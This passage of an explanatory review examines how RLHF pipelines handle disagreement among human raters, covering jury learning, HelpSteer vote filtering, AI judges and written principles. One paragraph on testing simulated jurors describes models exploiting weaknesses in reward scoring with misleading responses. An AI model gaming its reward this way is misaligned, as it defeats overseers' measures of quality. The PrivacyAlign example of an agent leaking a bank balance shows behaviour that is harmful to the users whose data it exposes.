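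In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue that existing preference data is seriously limited because raters choose between responses that are too similar. They surveyed 15,000 people, in representative samples from five countries, and found that people's preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading language models. The usual ways of collecting preferences therefore failed to capture how people differ, even on two of the main dimensions along which values vary around the world. Adding raters would not solve this, because they would still be choosing between similar responses.

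The researchers instead used a sampling method designed to produce more varied candidate responses. The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, contains almost 200,000 comparisons in several languages from annotators in five countries. A developer using it would still have to decide whose preferences should count.

### Showing an AI judge each annotator's view

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to using individual judgments during reinforcement learning. It studies AI agents that send messages on a user's behalf and may reveal too much. In one scenario, a user asks for an email to a funder requesting a $12,500 grant for a health fair, and GPT-5.5 includes the organisation's bank balance.

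The dataset has 1,350 scenarios and 3,516 annotations from 599 people. For each scenario, annotators compared two messages, marked whether each one leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, and explained their reasons. During training, an AI judge receives the two annotated messages, with a separate block of comments from each annotator, and compares two new messages from the model being trained. It scores which new message is better on a scale from −2 to 2. Each new message's reward is its average margin over the other messages the model wrote for the same scenario.

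The researchers compared this with a reward model trained to predict annotators' average preference and how many of them reported a leak. The table shows the percentage of messages that neither leaked sensitive information nor omitted anything important.

| Model | Before training | Trained reward model | Judge that sees the annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9 | 25.8 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 18.4 | 28.1 |
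| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1 | 26.1 | 32.6 |

The judge that saw individual annotations did better with all three models. But it also saw the annotators' explanations and their labels for omissions, neither of which the reward model was trained on. That could explain much of the gap, since models trained with the reward model tended to protect privacy by leaving out information the task needed. A judge that saw one merged summary of the annotations might have done equally well, but the study didn't test this.

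The method also differs from a jury because the developer doesn't choose who sits on the panel, and the judge combines the annotators' views by its own unstated rule. The judge is instructed to treat the annotations as guidance and apply its own best judgment. Most training scenarios had only two or three annotators, and Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward can obscure legitimate disagreement.

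A developer could bring the method closer to jury learning by running the judge once for each annotator, giving it only that person's comments, and combining the scores by a published rule. This would show how each annotator's view affected the reward. The method would still need annotations for every training scenario, and it would still be unclear whether the judge could predict what an annotator would think of a new message.

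### What has nobody tried?

No published experiment appears to have used the predicted scores of a simulated human panel, with seats chosen by the developer, as the reward for training a large language model. *Who Judges the Judge?* uses a panel of AI judges, but the system chooses the judges itself, selecting those it predicts will be most reliable for each text and giving the most reliable ones more weight. This method suits questions with one right answer, but it could exclude a judge that represents a dissenting group because that judge disagrees.

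The most informative experiment would train several copies of one language model, changing only the allocation of panel seats among groups or the rule for combining scores. Members of each group would then compare the chatbots without knowing which panel had shaped them. If a group preferred the chatbot whose panel gave it more seats, the panel would have had its intended effect. If no group could tell the chatbots apart, choosing the seats would have little practical value, however much the predicted scores differed.

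Researchers would also have to check whether the simulated jurors remain accurate during training. Reinforcement learning rewards a language model for exploiting any weakness in the scoring, and its responses gradually become less like those that people rated. Freedman suggests that a diverse panel would be harder to exploit, because a response would have to score well with many simulated jurors at once. But simulated jurors usually share a text encoder or a set of scoring functions, so the same misleading response could receive high scores from all of them. Collecting fresh ratings from some of the real jurors during training would show whether the simulated ones still predicted their views.

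## Why have most RLHF pipelines not adopted these methods?

Developers of leading chatbots publish little about their raters, so outsiders can only partly check how these companies treat disagreement. According to Nathan Lambert's regularly updated textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), as of 2026 no open model had been released with all its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. The largest recent human preference datasets released for particular models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. NVIDIA paid for several votes per comparison and then filtered out most of the disagreement.

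### What happens to dissenting votes?

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each response, and added two more if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. They kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped about 10 percent of samples because the ratings were still too far apart. Their vendor also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. About half of all annotations were left out of the dataset. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more, rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

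*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a similar procedure for more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five annotators rated each pair from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no option for a tie. The researchers kept the three closest ratings, dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points, and rounded their average to a whole number. They excluded pairs with a rounded average of 0 from reward model training. The table applies these rules to invented ratings.

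| Ratings | Ratings kept | Label for training |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −2, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | Response 2 is better |
| −2, 2, 3 | None, because they are too far apart | None |
| −1, 1, 1 | All three, with an average of 0.33 | None, because the average rounds to 0 |

These rules remove all disagreement from the reward model's training data. The three remaining ratings can favour different responses only if each is −1 or 1. Their average then rounds to 0, and the pair is not used in training. Even when five annotators split 3–2 with strong preferences on both sides, the training data shows only agreement, as in the first row. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 and attribute it partly to this filtering.

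The data are still in use. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA trained the reward model for one of its recent open models on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety examples, and votes from the chatbot comparison site Arena. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same mixture.

Other developers may collect only one vote per comparison. To test *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning how strong preferences are, researchers randomly kept one of MultiPref's four votes on each pair "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". A single vote can't show disagreement about that pair, but an annotator model could still learn from it if the developer recorded who cast it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that the datasets open to outside analysis contain prompts, responses, labels and often timestamps, but don't reliably identify raters.

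The premise therefore holds for the best-documented pipeline and is plausible but unconfirmed for the largest companies. Meta, for example, reported using over a million two-way comparisons for Llama 2, but for Llama 3 it gave only a total of 10 million samples, which also covered other kinds of training.

### What have developers adopted?

Some developers, such as NVIDIA, record how strongly raters prefer a response, but this information doesn't always reach the reward model. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the researchers kept only which of the two responses each rater preferred for training.

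Meta has gone further with Community Alignment, the dataset of deliberately varied responses. Zhang and Milli report that the February 2026 version has 233,319 comparisons and that at least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. Annotators explained their choices in 44 percent of cases. Some of the votes NVIDIA discarded are now available too, because Zhang and colleagues released the individual HelpSteer2 annotations with the support of the dataset's creators.

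Other projects ask the public which principles a model should follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere identified a target population, gathered principles from its members, and trained a language model on those principles.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to prompts whose ideal answer is debatable. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a reasoning model told to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals for changing the Model Spec, deferred others and rejected the rest.

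An average agreement of 80 percent could mean that everyone rejects the same fifth of the rankings, in which case OpenAI could change the rules and satisfy everyone. It could also mean that a fifth of people reject every ranking, in which case any change would displease more people than it satisfied. OpenAI focused on the preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research.

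Unfamiliarity with the alternatives doesn't explain that choice. One of the project's core contributors was Mitchell Gordon, the first author of *Jury Learning*.

### Whose judgment is the training supposed to follow?

A developer has little reason to preserve disagreement if annotators are only there to apply the developer's own views. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or hold authority over how the system behaves. The two kinds of evidence call for different treatment.

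| Annotators' role | Whom to recruit | Is agreement a sign of quality? | Example of a suitable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Yes | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Yes | Is its advice about a dose of medication correct? |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | No | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? |
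| Hold authority | A random, representative sample | No | Should it say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? |

The first role is close to prescriptive annotation, where a label that departs from the policy is an error. OpenAI's researchers described their work in these terms in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Coyne quotes their statement that "we are aligning to our preferences". They compared applicants' rankings with their own and generally rejected anyone who agreed less than 75 percent of the time.

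Anthropic's 2022 work shows that such screening was not technically necessary. Anthropic let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. It hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. But the reward model was still trained only on which response each rater had chosen, so it did not preserve the variety in their judgments.

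Purpose is a documented reason why OpenAI had not adopted these methods in 2022. It may also explain the company's current practice, but that is an inference, since Coyne relies mainly on self-reports in research papers from 2019 to 2024.

The best reply is that designers often have no view of their own for annotators to extend. OpenAI's researchers presumably didn't care whether people give gold or silver necklaces, and may have wanted the chatbot to give whatever answer users liked. Coyne points out that if designers want to follow the community's judgment, they should choose annotators who represent the community. Removing annotators who disagree with the designers would then work against that aim.

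Developers also don't always tell annotators what their role is. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but weren't told whether to apply the company's standards, the public's or their own. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain low agreement. If so, some of the disagreement would reflect different ideas of the job, and clearer instructions would be a better remedy than a more elaborate reward model.

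Coyne classes jury learning as a method that gives annotators authority, but the fit is imperfect. Coyne bases that authority on random, representative selection, whereas in jury learning the developer chooses the jury's makeup. A developer who picks a jury for its likely verdicts would be extending its own judgment while appearing to defer to others. Coyne similarly warns that a company could seem to pass responsibility to its annotators while keeping control.

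### Are dissenting votes too noisy to keep?

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA gave a more practical reason for filtering: without high agreement, the data can be noisy and make it harder for the model to learn what deserves a high score. They acknowledged that raters may also disagree because of taste, and chose the 2-point limit as a compromise between removing noise and keeping data.

Recent studies support the concern about noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the median annotator in PRISM gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. Some of these conflicts may not be mistakes, since similar prompts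 can deserve different scores.

Raters sometimes contradict themselves, but that is a poor reason to remove disagreement between different raters. Asking some raters the same question twice would identify unreliable votes more directly.

Pipelines could also filter judgments by strength of preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on judgments that one response was "much better", because slight preferences were less consistent. If two people strongly prefer opposite responses, this rule keeps both votes, while HelpSteer3's rules always remove at least one.

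Raters who agree can also share the same error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that long exposure to distressing material could push many raters' preferences in the same direction. A filter that removes comparisons on which raters disagree would keep those votes. They present this as a hypothesis to test, and note that most public evidence of strain in this kind of work comes from safety labelling and content moderation, not from comparing chatbot responses.

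A reward model trained on HelpSteer2, which filtered its annotators' votes, scored 88.8 percent on RewardBench. The same base model scored 66.1 percent when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. This gain doesn't show that the filtering worked, because HelpSteer2 also had better responses and clearer guidelines. A fair test would train one reward model on all the HelpSteer2 votes and another on the filtered ones, then ask people with minority preferences to judge the resulting chatbots.

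### Do extra votes cost too much?

A team that can afford 100,000 judgments can have one person compare each of 100,000 pairs of responses, or five people compare each of 20,000. If 60 percent of people prefer one response in a pair, measuring that share with a standard error of 10 percentage points takes 24 raters per pair, and the same budget would cover only about 4,200 pairs.

These are large sacrifices when data are expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the price of a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with the data typically arriving in weekly batches over six weeks. Teams often have to discard much of the early batches. The data also become outdated, because preference training works best with responses from the current family of models. A team that repeats comparisons therefore covers fewer of its new model's weaknesses before it has to collect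 data again.

These costs are well documented, but the claim that they lead many developers to collect only one vote is an inference. Cost can't explain NVIDIA's filtering, since the company had already paid for the votes it removed.

A developer also needs five votes on only some of the pairs. Suppose it collects 100,000 judgments, with one vote on each of 90,000 pairs and votes from five people on each of another 2,000. That covers 92,000 pairs, only 8 percent fewer than with single votes throughout. If 500 people share the work equally, each makes 200 judgments. An annotator model could learn from all of these judgments as long as the developer records who made them, and the developer could use the repeated comparisons to check whether the model's predictions match real disagreement.

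Recording which annotator made each judgment adds little to its cost, but having several annotators rate the same responses takes planning. Halpern and colleagues note that in many open datasets with diverse annotators, each person rates different responses. A developer who inherits such data can't get overlapping ratings without paying for new judgments.

### Do benchmarks and user tests favour the majority?

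Benchmarks give developers little reason to predict disagreement. RewardBench, for instance, only measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the response marked as better. Distributional reward models were no more accurate than ordinary ones on MultiPref, so they would probably do little better on such a test.

The benchmarks' effect on developers' choices is inferred, although what they measure is documented. Companies can also test chatbots on their own users and might find benefits that benchmarks miss.

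User tests can favour the majority too, however. Suppose 70 percent of users prefer response A and the rest prefer B. One chatbot always gives A, and another gives A 70 percent of the time. When users compare the two, the chatbots give the same response in 70 percent of trials. In the other 30 percent, the first gives A and the second gives B, and 70 percent of users choose A. If identical responses count as half a win, the first chatbot's win rate is

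0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

So the chatbot that ignores the minority wins. A chatbot that knew each user's preference would beat it, with a win rate of

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65

Commercial tests may encourage developers to personalise chatbots and discourage them from giving every user answers that reflect the range of opinion. No published work has shown that people prefer a chatbot trained on a simulated human panel. This lack of evidence alone could explain much of developers' hesitation, although no company has given it as a reason.

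### Do developers need one default, and does privacy stop them?

A company that offers a chatbot to everyone has to decide how the chatbot will behave before a user expresses any preference. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes most such decisions as defaults, which users can change by asking for a different tone, length or format. A smaller set of hard rules stays fixed. The company therefore has a reason to leave many disagreements between raters for users to settle later.

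That works for someone who wants shorter answers, but less well for a low-income student who has never heard of the grant the chatbot fails to mention. OpenAI calls defaults "powerful" and expects that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone. It has raised the possibility of several defaults that reflect different value systems, but it used its public-input exercise to update only one default.

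The need for one default chatbot doesn't rule out jury learning either, because a jury also produces a single verdict. It explains why a company might not train a separate chatbot for each group, but not why it wouldn't examine its choice of raters. This explanation for the neglect of panels is inferred and fairly weak.

Privacy may be another reason, though this is an inference. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports the majority choices of three people who compared responses. The study collected no names or demographic details, and gives the absence of personal data as one reason for not seeking approval from an ethics board. A larger project that recorded raters' race or politics might need that approval, as well as stronger security.

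This is one small study, and it doesn't report that privacy prevented research on disagreement. Annotator models can also work with random identifiers and no demographic details, though a long voting history can still reveal personal information. Privacy is a better reason to keep rater-level data inside a company than to avoid collecting it.

### Has AI feedback made the question obsolete?

Many developers now use language models to compare responses, which costs far less than hiring people. If these models supply all the preferences, there are no human votes to preserve. Rewards that a program can check need no judge at all, but they can't be used to assess whether a story is engaging.

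AI developers still use human preference data. In 2025, Wang and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leading labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, although academic studies find that AI preferences work about as well. The proportion of human to AI preference data used in the latest models is unknown. The shift towards AI feedback is well documented, but it is unclear how far this has reduced interest in human disagreement.

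AI judges can also make disagreement harder to see. *TaP* (2025), which describes a system that generates preference data automatically, compared human and AI annotators on 300 samples. People agreed with one another almost 80 percent of the time, and AI annotators more than 90 percent. Human-AI agreement was around 80 percent or higher, reaching 90 percent in one case. The paper concluded that AI annotations reliably reflect human preferences.

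A judge can achieve such figures while ignoring every minority view. Suppose that in every pair of responses, a share p of people prefer the more popular one. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 80 percent when p is about 0.89. A judge that always picks the more popular response never sides with the other 11 percent, yet it agrees with a random person 89 percent of the time, more often than two people agree with each other.

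AI judges may show high agreement only because they learned similar tendencies. To represent human disagreement, a developer would have to ask the judges to predict how human votes will split, then compare the predictions with the actual votes.

### Do written principles remove disagreement?

Developers also write rules for how a chatbot should behave and have language models apply them. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of this approach, a model judges responses against a list of principles. Clear rules can settle some disputes among raters, such as whether a chatbot should give medical advice, by specifying what the developer wants.

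Principles can also conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, imagine a tired user with trouble concentrating who asks a chatbot for help. The chatbot should be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid making patients anxious. An accurate list of possible diseases might frighten the user, but telling them to relax might be wrong, even if it soothes them. Two annotators who accept all three principles can choose different responses because they rank the principles differently.

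Buyl and colleagues call annotators' freedom to choose between responses "alignment discretion" and compare it with the discretion of judges. Courts give reasons, build on earlier decisions and allow appeals. An annotator's choice usually has none of these safeguards, and training can spread its effect to millions of conversations.

"AI Alignment at Your Discretion" measures discretion in two datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, by comparing people's choices with those that individual principles would favour. Annotators had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Reward models trained on their choices ranked the principles similarly, but language models trained with those reward models did not necessarily do so. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also differed significantly from the human annotators. Those models are now old, but the study shows that a model can depart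 from human priorities even when everyone starts with the same written principles.

The procedure for applying principles can also determine the outcome. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that in Constitutional AI, the model drew one principle at a time and used each one many times during training. If two conflicting principles come up equally often, about half the resulting labels will favour each side, whether people are evenly divided or nearly unanimous.

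In its public-input exercise, OpenAI called the Model Spec "inherently underspecified" and acknowledged that different models would interpret it differently. The model that ranked responses had learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. The raters who supplied that data may therefore still influence the result, even though nobody asked them about the new cases.

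Written principles move much of the disagreement to the people who write them, the models that interpret them, and the staff who approve changes. At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. This is an advantage, but consensus among staff doesn't show that users agree.

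Published principles give the public something to criticise, which a reward model's parameters don't. A developer could also have a representative panel judge cases where the principles conflict, then publish how the panel split and how it resolved the disagreement.

### Which explanations have the best evidence?

The table ranks the explanations by how directly the evidence connects them to developers' decisions. The first two concern what developers want from raters, so they would still apply if labels were cheaper.

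| Rank and explanation | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disagreement makes data noisy | NVIDIA gave this reason for its filtering | Other developers filter for the same reason |
| 2. Raters extend the designers' judgment | OpenAI's researchers described their aim this way in 2022 | The aim still guides how companies choose raters |
| 3. Extra votes cost too much | Human comparisons are expensive and soon outdated | Cost is why many developers collect one vote |
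| 4. AI feedback and written principles replace raters | Developers use both widely | They have reduced interest in human disagreement |
| 5. Tests reward the majority's choice | Common benchmarks score a single preferred response | Scores determine which reward models companies use |
| 6. Companies need one default | OpenAI's public-input exercise updated one set of defaults | This discourages the use of panels |
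| 7. Rater data threaten privacy | One small study avoided collecting personal data | Privacy keeps developers from recording who voted |
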